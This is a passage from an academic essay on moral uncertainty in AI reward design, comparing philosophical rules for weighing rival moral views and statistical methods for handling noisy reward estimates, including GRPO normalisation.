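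Harman contrasts empirical and moral uncertainty using two people with the same credences. Barbara, a police officer with poor aim, has promised to practise at a shooting range. She is 90 per cent sure that the range is empty, but there is a 10 per cent chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He is 90 per cent sure that he ought to, but after listening to a conservative speaker he has a 10 per cent credence that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. If it is grave enough on the speaker's view, both Barbara and Bob would maximise expected choiceworthiness by breaking their promises.

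Harman agrees about Barbara but thinks that Bob should teach Sue. Barbara doesn't know whether she would be shooting at someone, whereas Bob knows all the relevant facts, including that he would be treating his daughter worse than his son because she is female. On Harman's view, which she calls Actualism, what people should do usually depends on their beliefs about the facts and on which moral view is true, not on their moral credences.

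Harman's main argument is that if people's moral credences determine what they should do, someone who is certain of a false moral view should act on it and is not to blame for doing so. But she thinks a Mafia member who sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people is clearly to blame for killing them. She concludes that moral credences do not determine what people should do.

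Sepielli replies that a standard can be useful for guiding action without excusing those who follow it. He also denies that Bob's case is a counterexample, because the relevant probability is how likely the moral claim is to be true, which may differ from how likely Bob thinks it is. Sepielli puts the probability of the speaker's claim at about zero, but acknowledges that this expresses his own credences. His reply therefore answers the objection based on Bob's case but gives a designer no neutral source of probabilities. It does imply that a designer's credence isn't correct merely because the designer holds it.

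Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, compares Carla, who is baking a cake and is fairly sure that an unmarked bottle contains sweetener rather than arsenic, with Martha, who is fairly sure that eating steak is permissible. He argues that Carla must not use the bottle, but that Martha may eat the steak if doing so is in fact permissible. He starts with the simplest principle that would condemn Martha, which is that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is definitely permissible. If Martha were sure of this principle and knew that eating tofu was definitely permissible, any doubt about eating steak would let her deduce that it was wrong. She therefore could not coherently be almost sure that eating steak was permissible. Weatherson considers this result absurd.

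Defenders can avoid this result by distinguishing two senses of "wrong". Martha may be unsure whether eating steak is objectively wrong and still conclude that it is an unreasonable risk given what she knows. Weatherson considers a principle of this form, on which Martha's choice is irrational instead of immoral, and finds that verdict implausible too. He argues that moral uncertainty is less like uncertainty about arsenic than like uncertainty about what makes a person's own life go well, where he thinks such principles are also implausible. He doesn't try to refute every such principle individually.

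He adds that anyone moved by a principle of moral caution would be acting from an unattractive concern for doing right as such, which philosophers call moral fetishism. Sepielli answers this charge in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation* (2016). The charge also seems weak against a designer, because a designer may include both welfare and honesty in a reward out of concern for bereaved people, who need comfort and may also deserve the truth.

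Weatherson also points out that public policy seldom offers a morally safe option. A legislator who bans meat interferes with people's liberty, perhaps without good enough reason. Designers who set rewards for millions of users are in a similar position, because withholding comfort and concealing facts are both morally risky. Intuitions about choosing between steak and tofu, where tofu is clearly the safe choice, may therefore be a poor guide to reward design.

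For reward models, the dispute is only about moral uncertainty, because estimation noise is uncertainty about a fact and both sides agree that factual uncertainty matters. Under Actualism, reply B should get a reward of 7 if the welfare view is true and 3 if the honesty view is true. The average of 5 is then wrong either way, however accurate the estimates are, so merging the two kinds of uncertainty is a mistake even when computing only the mean. Actualism is coherent as a standard for judging designers afterwards, but it fails as a procedure for choosing a reward, for the reason Sepielli gives.

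### Acting on the most probable view

A designer could also act on whichever view has the highest credence. Philosophers call this rule "my favourite theory", and Sepielli cites a 2014 paper by Gustafsson and Torpman as a defence of it. With a credence of 0.6 in the welfare view, the designer scores the letters by welfare alone, so B gets 7, A gets 5 and C gets 4.5. The rule needs no common scale, because it never compares a value on one view with a value on another.

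Under this rule, only noise within the favoured view matters. The letter that is both unfamiliar and disputed is worth 7 on the welfare view, with a noise variance of 4, and 3 on the honesty view, with a noise variance of 1. Someone who favours the welfare view should use only the mean of 7 and the variance of 4. An ensemble trained on both groups' labels would give the wrong mean and the wrong variance.

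The rule ignores stakes, so in Harman's opening case it would recommend the act with a 10 per cent chance of being a grave wrong. It is also unstable, because a small error in credences near 0.5 can change the ranking. If the designer's credence in the welfare view falls from 0.51 to 0.49, reply B's score drops from 7 to 3, which moves it from first place to last. Its expected choiceworthiness would fall only from 5.04 to 4.96.

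Choosing by the favourite view also makes the ranking depend on how finely the designer divides the views. Suppose the designer splits the welfare view's credence of 0.6 equally between two versions that agree about all three letters. The honesty view, at 0.4, is now the favourite, so reply A comes first even though the letters haven't changed. Expected choiceworthiness gives B 5.4 whether or not the welfare view is split.

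MacAskill and Ord also argue against a related rule, "my favourite option", on which a person picks the option most likely to be right. This rule also ignores stakes, but it can lead to a different choice from acting on the most probable view. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.4 in a view that ranks B first and 0.3 in each of two views that rank A first. Acting on the most probable view means choosing B, while "my favourite option" means choosing A, which has a 60 per cent chance of being best.

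### Four versions of the expected value

So far, each view has given every reply a single value, but moral views can also differ about how to value a gamble. In *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, Dietrich and Jabarian (2021) model each option as a lottery over outcomes, and each moral view gives a value to every lottery. Some views, which they call "of vNM type" after von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of expected utility theory, value a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values. A risk-averse view values a lottery at less than that average.

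They imagine someone with a credence of 0.5 in each of two views. Option 1 has a guaranteed outcome, worth 4 on one view and 0 on the other. Option 2 is a coin toss between an outcome that both views value at 4 and one that both value at 0. Both views are risk-averse, so they value the toss at 1 instead of its expected value of 2.

Averaging the views' values in the usual way gives option 1 a 2 and option 2 a 1. The ordinary rule is therefore neutral to moral risk but takes its attitude to factual risk from the views themselves. Here it penalises only the factual gamble, even though both options offer the same chances of 4 and 0. Dietrich and Jabarian describe four versions of the rule, which differ in what each view evaluates before the averaging:

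- In the standard version, each view evaluates the option, including its factual risk.
- In the ex-post version, each view evaluates each final outcome, when no uncertainty is left.
- In the ex-ante version, each view evaluates the overall distribution of values, which contains both factual and moral risk.
- In the reverse version, each view evaluates the distribution of values across moral views with the factual outcome held fixed.

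The versions also differ in the case of the three letters. Suppose the uncertainty about the fable is whether it will console the friend or baffle her. Suppose too that, on both views, consoling her is worth 7, baffling her is worth 3, and an even chance of either is worth 4, one point below the average.

| Version | Risk it penalises | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
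| Standard | Factual | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | B |
| Ex-post | Neither | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | A and B |
| Ex-ante | Both | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | C |
| Reverse | Moral | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | A |

These scores match those from the variance penalty with β at 2, when the designer penalised noise only, nothing, the lumped variance and moral variance only. Penalising the lumped variance therefore has a possible philosophical basis, because it corresponds to the ex-ante version if every moral view has the risk aversion that the penalty implies.

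In a 2018 version of the paper, Dietrich and Jabarian conditionally defended the ex-ante version because it respects people's beliefs about the right attitude to risk. Someone who is certain that risk aversion is correct seems to have no reason to exempt moral risk. The later version of the paper leaves the choice open.

The risk aversion that a moral view implies may not extend to moral risk. A view can count against gambling with a grieving person's feelings without implying anything about a gamble between that view and a rival. Engineers who penalise the lumped variance also cannot claim this defence automatically, because the size of their penalty usually comes from β or from tuning, and neither is connected to the risk aversion implied by the welfare view or the honesty view.

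Views may also disagree about risk. Suppose the welfare view is risk-neutral and values an even chance of 7 or 3 at 5, while the honesty view still values it at 4. The standard version then scores reply A at 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5 and reply B at 5. The ex-ante version scores both replies at 4.5, so all three letters tie.

Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all versions of the rule agree exactly when the decision-maker is certain that the true view is of vNM type. If every view values a lottery at its average, each version is an average of averages, and the law of total expectation makes them all equal. If the decision-maker gives any credence to a view that does not value lotteries this way, the versions differ for some option. Dietrich and Jabarian doubt that many people, if any, are that certain. Ordinary reward training avoids the disagreement by assumption, since it maximises average reward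 and so treats a gamble as worth its average.

The versions also need different information from a reward model. The ex-post version needs only the mean. The ex-ante version needs the merged distribution of values and each view's attitude to risk. The standard version needs the uncertainty within each view, and the reverse version needs the spread across views for each factual outcome. A model that reports only the merged distribution leaves out information needed for these last two versions.

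Dietrich and Jabarian argue that we cannot treat the question of which moral view is right as one more unknown fact in the standard theories of choice, because those theories keep beliefs about the world separate from values. If a possible state of the world includes the true moral view, it already determines how good every consequence is, so beliefs about the world are no longer separate from values.

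The choice between the mean and minimum rules for ensembles has a close formal parallel in the "original position", a thought experiment about people who do not know who in society they will be or what they will value. Harsanyi argued that such people should maximise expected utility, and Rawls that they should make the worst result as good as possible. Applied to moral views alone, Rawls's rule gives reply B a 3 but leaves reply A at 5, because both views value the fable at 5 on average. The minimum over an ensemble lowers both replies' scores, because it also treats noise as a possible worst case.

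### Stochastic dominance

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2019) develops a rule that requires no choice between attitudes to risk, which is to reject stochastically dominated options. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it has at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and a higher chance for some level. The rule needs only a ranking of results by value, not a measure of how much better one is than another, although Tarsney's main argument assumes more. To apply the rule across moral views, a designer must still be able to rank a result on one view against a result on another.

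On their own, none of the three replies dominates another. Reply C is certain to reach 4, while A and B reach it only half the time, but only A and B can reach 5. Tarsney's main result is that uncertainty about everything else of value in the world can change this. Suppose this background value is independent of the reply and follows a double exponential distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, with a standard deviation of about 7 points. When it is added to the value of each reply, A and B both dominate C, because their average, which is half a point higher, now gives them a better chance of reaching every level.

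Stochastic dominance treats both kinds of uncertainty alike. A and B offer the same chances of the same values, so neither dominates the other. Stochastic dominance is less demanding than maximising expected value when an option's advantage depends on a tiny chance of something enormously good. Tarsney shows that background uncertainty makes dominance harder to achieve in those cases, so people may decline such gambles.

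### Lowering credence where estimates are unreliable

Ordinary expected choiceworthiness uses the same credences for every option. Szabo and Modgil argue that credence in a view should fall wherever the view's evaluation of an option is unreliable. They give each combination of option a and view m a factor g(a, m), which is above 0 and at most 1, and compute

adjusted credence = g(a, m) × c_m / (sum of g(a, k) × c_k over all views k).

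The factor can reflect limited computing time, uncertainty about distant consequences, or novelty. Novelty is a problem for views that rely on rules. A rule against vehicles in a park, for example, was not written with ambulances in mind. Another version of their method uses the smaller of the factor and the original credence instead of multiplying them.

The main example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. The left room contains scarce insulin, the right room contains an unconscious patient, and the robot can put out only one fire. It has a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and 0.4 in a deontological rule to help anyone in immediate danger. The utilitarian case for the left room rests on a hasty forecast that the blockade will continue, so the utilitarian evaluation of that room gets a factor of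 0.1. For the left room, the credence in utilitarianism therefore falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.4) = 0.13, or to 0.2 with the second version.

Utilitarianism assigns a value of 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, and the rule assigns 0 to the left and 3 to the right. With the second version, the left room scores 0.2 and the right room 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. The original credences give scores of 0.6 and 1.2, so the robot would have saved the patient with those too.

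The adjustment does change the decision when Szabo and Modgil replace the deontological rule with two-level utilitarianism, under which the robot follows a rule if one applies and otherwise calculates consequences. A rule to save lives supports the right room and needs no forecast, so that evaluation gets a factor of 1. The other three evaluations depend on calculations the robot does badly, so each gets 0.1.

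| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Value on act utilitarianism | 1 | 0 |
| Value on two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 3 |
| Adjusted credence in act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Adjusted credence in two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| Weighted average | 2.2 | 2.61 |

Both views rank the left room higher, but the robot goes to the right. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every view ranks one option above another, the overall ranking does too. Szabo and Modgil prove that the problem is general. Two-level utilitarianism gives the right room a value of 3, and act utilitarianism gives the left room a value of 1. If the context can shift each room's credences freely, it can put nearly all the weight on these two values, so that the right room ranks higher. The same is possible whenever one view's value for the worse option is higher than another view's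 value for the better one.

Szabo and Modgil defend the Pareto violation as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the total. Their example is admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. In their account, women had a higher admission rate than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. They conclude that the violation shows the limits of methods that ignore context and is not a defect in their own method.

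The comparison with Berkeley is less reassuring than it looks, because the weights there were actual numbers of applicants, and men and women did apply to different departments. The robot faces one choice, and whichever view is true holds for both rooms. If its credences are probabilities that a view is true, they cannot depend on which room it is evaluating. Szabo and Modgil mostly treat credences as shares of a population and adjust them for how well a view suits a given context. This makes the adjustment easier to understand, but the robot still overrides a unanimous ranking.

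The adjustment also fails to correct the unreliable estimates. Both evaluations of the left room get a factor of 0.1, so rescaling returns the credences to their original values and the room's score stays at 2.2, as if its estimates were perfectly reliable. The right room's score rises from 1.2 to 2.61 only because act utilitarianism's value of 0 for it gets less weight. The method cannot correct reply A either. Both views value the fable at 5, so changing the credences leaves its average at 5, however noisy the estimates are.

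The choice of room also depends on an arbitrary zero point. Adding 3 to both of act utilitarianism's values does not change the left room's advantage on that view, but the left room now scores 4 and the right room 3, so the robot goes left. If the credences were the same for every option, adding a constant to one view's values would change every score equally and leave the choice the same. As Dietrich and Jabarian note, the standard rule requires views to share only a unit of value, not a zero point.

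Szabo and Modgil are right that the robot should distrust its case for the left room. Both views' values for that room depend on the same forecast about the blockade, so they may agree only because of a shared error. But any such error is factual, so shrinking the estimates is a more direct remedy than changing the credences.

Suppose we move each unreliable estimate nine-tenths of the way towards the average for comparable rooms, which is 0.5 on act utilitarianism and 2 on two-level utilitarianism. Act utilitarianism's values become 0.55 for the left room and 0.45 for the right. Two-level utilitarianism's value for the left room falls from 4 to 2.2, but its value for the right room is reliable, so it stays at 3. With the original credences, the left room scores 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 2.2 = 1.21 and the right room scores 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.47.

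The robot again saves the patient, but this time without overriding a unanimous ranking, because two-level utilitarianism now ranks the right room higher. The robot would go left if the assumed average for comparable rooms were above about 2.7 on two-level utilitarianism. The designer could check this factual assumption against past fires. If every view still ranked the left room higher after shrinkage, the robot would always choose it, because an average with fixed weights cannot reverse a unanimous ranking.

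## Putting moral views on a common scale when their values are noisy

So far, the bereavement example has assumed that a point on the welfare view is worth as much as a point on the honesty view. Penalizing the lumped variance also assumes that the two views share a zero.

### What a moral view leaves open

A moral view ranks options and sets the relative sizes of the gaps between them. On the honesty view, the fable (reply A) beats the letter that leaves out the fact (reply B) by 2 points, and the plain letter (reply C) beats reply B by 1.5, so the second gap is three quarters of the first. Multiplying every value by 5 and then adding 100 would not change that ratio or anything the view recommends. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* calls the original and rescaled values informationally equivalent, and notes that philosophers traditionally assume there is no privileged zero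 point.

This freedom causes little trouble for the noise variance s², which measures how far an estimate may lie from the true value on one view. Adding a constant to every value leaves s² unchanged. Multiplying every value by k multiplies s² by k², but it also multiplies τ², the variance of the view's true values across options, by k². The shrinkage factor τ² / (τ² + s²) therefore stays the same, so a designer can correct each view's estimates for noise before asking how the views compare.

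Moral variance can change when a constant is added to every value on one view, because it depends on the distance between values on different views. Suppose the designer adds 10 to every value on the honesty view and keeps the penalty at a quarter of the lumped variance.

| Reply | Welfare view | Honesty view plus 10 | Mean | Noise variance | Moral variance | Penalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
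| A | 5 | 15 | 10 | 4 | 25 | 2.75 |
| B | 7 | 13 | 10 | about 0 | 9 | 7.75 |
| C | 4.5 | 14.5 | 9.5 | about 0 | 25 | 3.25 |

With the original numbers, C came first with 4.5 and the other two letters had 4 each. Now B is first by a wide margin, although the ranking under each view is unchanged. The honesty value is now higher than the welfare value for all three letters, and the gap is smallest for B, which ranks last on the honesty view and first on the welfare view. Subtracting 10 instead would put B last.

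Expected choiceworthiness requires only that the moral views share a unit. Adding the constant raises all three means by 5, so A and B still tie for first. Doubling the honesty view's original values instead gives means of 7.5 for A, 6.75 for C and 6.5 for B, so B drops from joint first to last.

### Choosing a reference point

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, met the zero-point problem in work on cautious robots. In their example, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot after considering only maps with grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. Their method treats the written reward as evidence of what the engineer wanted. The probability of each candidate reward function w is proportional to

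prior(w) × e^(β w·φ) / Z(w).

Here φ lists the average features of the route the robot takes when it follows the written reward on the training map, such as how much grass it crosses. The product w·φ is the value of that behaviour if w is what the engineer wanted, and β is larger for an engineer who is better at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up e^(β w·φ) over all the rewards the engineer could have written. Since the training map has no lava, the evidence does not distinguish candidates that punish lava from those that reward it.

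Adding a constant to the value of every route multiplies the numerator and Z(w) by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. But the robot's plan can change if the constant differs between candidate rewards. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write, "Rewards need a reference point." The robot samples several candidates and chooses the route with the best worst-case value among them. If the constants make one of two actions worth 0 on every candidate, the robot chooses that action unless the other is better on every candidate.

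Researchers have tried three ways to put candidate reward functions on a common scale. The first sets the value of the starting state to 0, so an uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. The second sets the value of the average behaviour on the training map to 0. The third adjusts each candidate for the total reward available across all routes. The second worked best in a preliminary comparison on simulated maps, probably because the test maps resembled the training map, and the researchers expect the best choice to vary. In the main experiments, also on simulated maps, the method helped the robot avoid lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also lists comparison with baseline features as one way to compute a cautious policy.

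The three letters show how much depends on the choice of reference. Suppose the designer measures how much higher a reply scores than a reference under each moral view, then subtracts a quarter of the variance of that difference.

| Reference | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0 | −2 | −1.5 | A |
| Reply B | −2 | 0 | −1.5 | B |
| Reply C | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | C |
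| Average of the three | −0.39 | −0.39 | −0.56 | A and B |

Adding 10 to the honesty view no longer affects any of these numbers. But whichever letter serves as the reference wins, because its lead over itself is certain to be 0. The starting policy's average reply is a reasonable reference if the aim is to improve on that policy without much risk. Banerjee and colleagues use the variance of the estimated improvement, which is already unaffected by adding a constant to a view, because the changes that training makes to the replies' probabilities sum to zero and the constant cancels. This is no longer true when they set the covariances to zero as a shortcut in their experiments.

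### Whether two views can share a unit

A reference point fixes the zero of each view's scale but not its unit. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give the example of a choice to quadruple the population while halving average wellbeing. Total wellbeing doubles, so total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, favours the change. Average utilitarianism opposes it. Without a common unit, we can't tell whether making the change is a bigger mistake on the average view than refusing it is on the total view.

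Hudson and Gracely hold that values can never be compared across moral theories, and Broome holds that they almost never can. Broome argues that each theory values a change in population in its own units, and nothing converts one theory's units into another's. If these sceptics are right, a designer can still measure the noise in each view's estimates, but neither the moral variance nor the lumped variance has any meaning. The designer could still act on the most probable view.

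Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, answers that some views share enough content to supply a common unit. Clara, for example, is certain that only consequences matter and that pleasure is good, but she is unsure whether beauty is also good. Both views she is considering value pleasure in the same way and for the same reasons, so a unit of pleasure can serve as the unit for both. If her credence that only pleasure matters is 0.6, an option with 10 units of pleasure, and beauty worth 5 more on the other view, has an expected value of 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 12. Two views with no value in common can be comparable through a third. For example, a view that values both pleasure and knowledge links a view that values only pleasure with one that values only knowledge.

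The letters would fit this pattern if both views valued comfort equally and the honesty view subtracted 4 points for misleading someone by omission. Reply B, with 7 points of comfort, would then be worth 3 on the honesty view and 7 on the other. The other two letters mislead nobody, so each would have the same value on both views. Without an explanation like this, the numbers in the example are only an assumption.

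Tarsney also allows for rough comparisons. A view that gives badly off people twice the weight of others may count the badly off for more than utilitarianism does, or the well off for less, so its weight for the badly off might be anywhere from one to two times the utilitarian weight. Rough limits can be enough for a decision. If a point on the honesty view is worth between 1 and 2 points on the welfare view, reply A is at least joint best throughout that range, but reply B beats C only while the ratio is below 1.67.

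Tarsney concedes that groups of comparable views may be "few, small, and far between", but argues that even a few refute the claim that moral uncertainty always rules out weighing. Values can also be incomparable within a single view, as when someone must choose between defending their country and caring for a sick relative. He therefore proposes distinguishing uncertainties that allow comparison from those that do not, instead of distinguishing factual from moral uncertainty. Under this proposal, a designer may average over some moral uncertainty exactly as over noise, but must treat the rest separately.

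*Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons* (Riedener, 2019) argues that comparisons between moral views result from ideal deliberation, under certain norms of reasoning, about what an uncertain person ought to do, and not from the content of the views. A common unit of this kind does not exist before the deliberation, so no quantity of preference labels could reveal it.

*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* prefers a proposal by Carr (2020) that does without moral theories. A person assigns credences directly to the possible values of an option, whatever the source of that value. A designer would then have a credence of 0.5 that reply B is worth 7 and 0.5 that it is worth 3, with no need to convert between views. Reply A has the same distribution because of noise, so a designer who used this method would need to record separately which possibilities more labels could rule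 out.

Some views may only rank options, without assigning them numbers. Such a view has no option spread, and the usual noise variance does not apply to it. It could rank giving $4,999 to a malaria charity below giving $5,000, and bombing a school below both, but it could not count the bombing as much worse. *The Hard Problem* expresses doubt that any credible view is like this. It calls it more plausible that some views assign a range of values, just as Chile has a range of latitudes. Being uncertain about Chile's latitude would be a mistake, because there is no single latitude to discover. If reply B is worth "3 to 5" in this sense, the width of the range is neither noise variance nor moral variance, and a penalty that treats it as either misrepresents the view.

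### Giving each view an equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues base the common scale on the statistics of each view's values. Under their principle of equal say, two views with the same credence should have equal influence over decisions. A poorly chosen unit can violate this principle. For example, if average and total utilitarianism are scaled to agree about the stakes in a world with one person, the total view dominates nearly every real decision about population, but the average view dominates if they are scaled to agree in a world with 10^100 people.

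The rival methods rescale the views so that one of the following quantities is the same for all of them.

| Method | Quantity made equal | Main objection from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Best value minus worst | Favours views that sort options into two clusters |
| Max-mean | Best value minus average | Treats mirror-image views differently |
| Mean-min | Average minus worst value | Treats mirror-image views differently |
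| Deviation from the median | Average distance from the median option | Only one of their two formal arguments can support it |
| Mean difference | Average gap between two options | Only one of their two formal arguments can support it |
| Variance | Average squared distance from the mean | None that they consider decisive |

Their argument against the range method, which Lockhart proposed for single decisions, uses the example of Sophie. She has 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 per cent in an absolute prohibition on lying. Giving both theories the same range makes one lie as bad as going from the best utilitarian outcome to the worst. Sophie must then tell the truth to a murderer who is looking for her family, even if her credence in the prohibition falls to 0.000001 per cent, because the lie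 would still count as much as 200 lives.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer two formal arguments for equalizing variance. The first measures a view's influence by its distance from the nearest view that is indifferent between all options. If a view values two options at −4 and 1, the nearest indifferent view values both at −1.5. The straight-line distance between the two views is proportional to the standard deviation of the values, so equal distances mean equal variances. Other definitions of distance support equalizing the range or the deviation from the median instead. They find straight-line distance more natural but accept that this argument does not settle the matter.

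The second argument treats views as voters and is based on what a view gains from a tiny increase in credence. Suppose two options differ in value by d according to that view. The chance that the extra credence reverses their overall ranking is proportional to d, since a larger gap can overturn a larger lead for the other option. If the ranking reverses, the view gains d. The expected gain is therefore proportional to d², and the average of d² over all pairs of options is twice the variance. If only the chance of changing the outcome mattered, the same argument would support using the mean difference instead. Both arguments rest on proofs, and the second also needs assumptions about which options and views are likely. Neither uses experimental evidence or accounts for noise in the values.

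Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would equalise the variance of each moral view's values across all the decisions a person might face, weighted by their prior probability, rather than within each decision separately. Rescaling within each decision can produce cycles, in which a person should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. It also prevents a decision from mattering more on one view than on another, even though a lie may be a minor matter for a utilitarian and a grave one for a Kantian.

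Rescaling each view to the same variance makes the ranking of the letters unstable. With only A and B available, the two tie. Adding C changes the variances so that a point on the honesty view counts for as much as 1.27 points on the welfare view, which moves A ahead of B even though C ranks last.

Rescaling across all decisions is much harder to carry out, because it requires knowing where each option stands among all possible options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, which need not be a usable procedure. A designer does need one, and could get it by estimating each view's variance from a large, varied sample of requests and keeping the resulting units fixed.

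Armstrong, who worked with them on the problem, is less convinced. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he shows that adding copies of existing options changes the variance but not the range. With equal variances, if a policy produced a great many near-copies of reply C, a point on the honesty view would count for 1.61 welfare points instead of 1.27. Equalising the range would keep the figure at 1.25. A prior over options could divide one option's probability among its copies, but someone would have to decide what counts as a copy.

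Irrelevant distinctions can also change the variance. Armstrong's example is whether the light from a distant star is slightly redder or bluer than expected. If a plan can specify a separate choice for each colour, the average plan is less extreme. Splitting one situation into two equally likely ones halves its contribution to the variance of the plans' expected values, even when every view agrees that the difference does not matter. The range method avoids this problem as well, but it is a poor choice for noisy estimates. If 100 replies are equally good and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, their estimated values will have an average range of about 10, and more replies would widen it. Noise also inflates the variance, but by a fixed amount that a designer can subtract.

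### What noise does to a normalised view

Suppose the welfare view and the honesty view each have a credence of 0.5 and a true variance of 1 across a large set of replies. The welfare values contain no noise, but labellers have supplied much less information about honesty, so those estimates have a noise variance of 3. Their observed variance is 1 + 3 = 4, and their observed standard deviation is 2. There are three plausible weights for an honesty estimate, measured from the average:

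- Dividing by the observed standard deviation gives a weight of 1/2. The two sets of scores now have the same spread, but three quarters of the variance in the honesty scores is noise. A true difference of 1 point on the honesty view counts for only half as much as the same difference on the welfare view.
- Dividing by the true standard deviation gives a weight of 1. The units are now correct, but all the noise remains. The honesty scores vary twice as much as the welfare scores, so the view with the worse data has more influence.
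- The Bayesian answer is to keep the correct unit and replace each estimate with the expected true value. For normally distributed values and errors, the shrinkage factor is 1 / (1 + 3), which gives a weight of 1/4.

With true variance τ² and noise variance s², the three weights are 1/√(τ² + s²), 1/τ and τ/(τ² + s²). If τ² = 1 and s² = 3, they equal 1/2, 1 and 1/4. Suppose reply X beats reply Y by 0.6 on the welfare view, but the honesty estimates put Y ahead by 2. Under the first two weights, Y's honesty lead counts for 1 and 2 points, so Y wins either way. Under the third, it counts for 0.5, which is Y's expected true lead on honesty. This is less than 0.6, so the designer should choose X.

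The loss from a wrong weight can be large. The table below gives the true value, averaged across the two views, of the highest-scoring of 100 replies. Values are relative to the average reply, and the calculation assumes that the views' values and the errors are independent and normally distributed.

| Weight on the honesty estimates | Average value of the chosen reply |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore them) | 1.25 |
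| 1/4 (Bayesian) | 1.40 |
| 1/2 (observed spread) | 1.33 |
| 1 (true spread, no shrinkage) | 1.12 |

Converting the honesty view to the right unit without removing the noise gives worse results than ignoring the view. These figures are calculated from the stated assumptions, not measured in an experiment.

The unit must come from the true spread, not from the spread of the shrunken estimates. If the designer first shrinks the estimates to a quarter of their size, their standard deviation falls to 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 would then double the estimates and restore the weight of 1/2.

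Scaling by the observed spread also makes the exchange rate between the views depend on the labelling budget. Ten times as many honesty labels would cut the noise variance to about 0.3 and raise the weight on honesty from 0.5 to 0.88, as if honesty had become more important. The Bayesian weight would also rise, from 0.25 to 0.77, but this is because the designer would have better evidence of the true scores, while a true point on the honesty view would be worth the same as before.

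### Subtracting noise in group-normalised training

A popular training method already divides rewards by their observed spread. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several replies to one request, scores each of them, and converts each score r to

(r − group average) / group standard deviation.

The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the reply. A developer who kept a separate reward model for each moral view and converted its scores in this way would equalise the views' variance within each decision, including the variance due to noise. The honesty scores would then be spread as widely on a request where the replies hardly differ according to the honesty view as on one that involves a serious deception.

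*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how noise distorts the method even with a single reward. In its example, the policy produces four replies to a user who wants a brief, practical tip. The reward model scores a short, useful reply at 8 and a padded, repetitive one at 20. The high score raises the group average to 9, so the good reply gets an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one gets +1.66.

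Their remedy has three steps. The reward model first predicts an interval for each reply's reward, which they convert into a noise variance for that reply. They then subtract the group's average noise variance from the observed variance of the scores to estimate the signal variance, meaning the variance of the true rewards. Finally, they compute

advantage = [signal variance / (signal variance + reply's noise variance)] × (r − group average) / √(signal variance).

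With an observed variance of 4 and a noise variance of 3 for every reply, the signal variance is 1 and the total weight is 1/4, the Bayesian answer. Pan and colleagues say that their formula reduces to ordinary GRPO when the noise is the same for every reply. The order of the replies is the same, but the updates are half as large in this example. Requests with noisy scores therefore influence training less than those with reliable scores, which seems sensible.

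To convert an interval to a noise variance, Pan and colleagues divide the interval's full width by a normal quantile, although for a normal distribution that quantile corresponds to half the width. A noise variance of 0.75 would therefore enter the formula as 3. With a true signal variance of 1, the observed variance would be 1.75, and subtracting 3 would give a negative estimate of the signal variance. Their formula replaces negative results with a small positive number, which would reduce the advantages to almost nothing.

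A more basic problem is that the interval measures the scatter of labels instead of the error in the estimated reward, as the spread from a distribution head does. It is meant to contain the ratings that replies receive, so for reply B it must cover both the 7s and the 3s, however many labels there are. At the paper's standard setting of 90 per cent coverage, a width of 4 becomes a noise variance of 5.9. If the signal variance is 1, reply B keeps only about a seventh of its advantage. Pan and colleagues' guarantee for individual replies also assumes that ratings have a single peak, but a dispute between two camps produces two peaks. A fable unlike anything in the data could also receive an interval that is too narrow, since the calibration data come from familiar material.

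Pan and colleagues tested the intervals on three public datasets by measuring how well the reward model predicted ratings for the half of the test replies with the lowest estimated uncertainty. The share of variation explained was 0.543 on HelpSteer, against 0.527 for the best earlier method, 0.794 against 0.770 on UltraFeedback, and 0.985 against 0.955 on PKU-SafeRLHF. They also claim less reward hacking in the abstract, but they report no results from training a policy and leave broader tests of online training to future work. The paper therefore gives a sound derivation for subtracting noise from the group variance but no test of it in training.

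### Small credences and enormous stakes

A common unit can let a view that almost nobody believes outweigh all the others, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine someone with a 0.0001 per cent credence that lying is wrong unless it brings a benefit as great as saving 10^100 lives. The rest of their credence is in utilitarianism. If a life has the same value under both views, the expected loss from a lie is equivalent to 10^94 lives, so this person must not lie even to save billions. Armstrong describes a more extreme view that multiplies average wellbeing by 2 to the power of the population. For ten thousand people, the multiplier has more than 3,000 digits.

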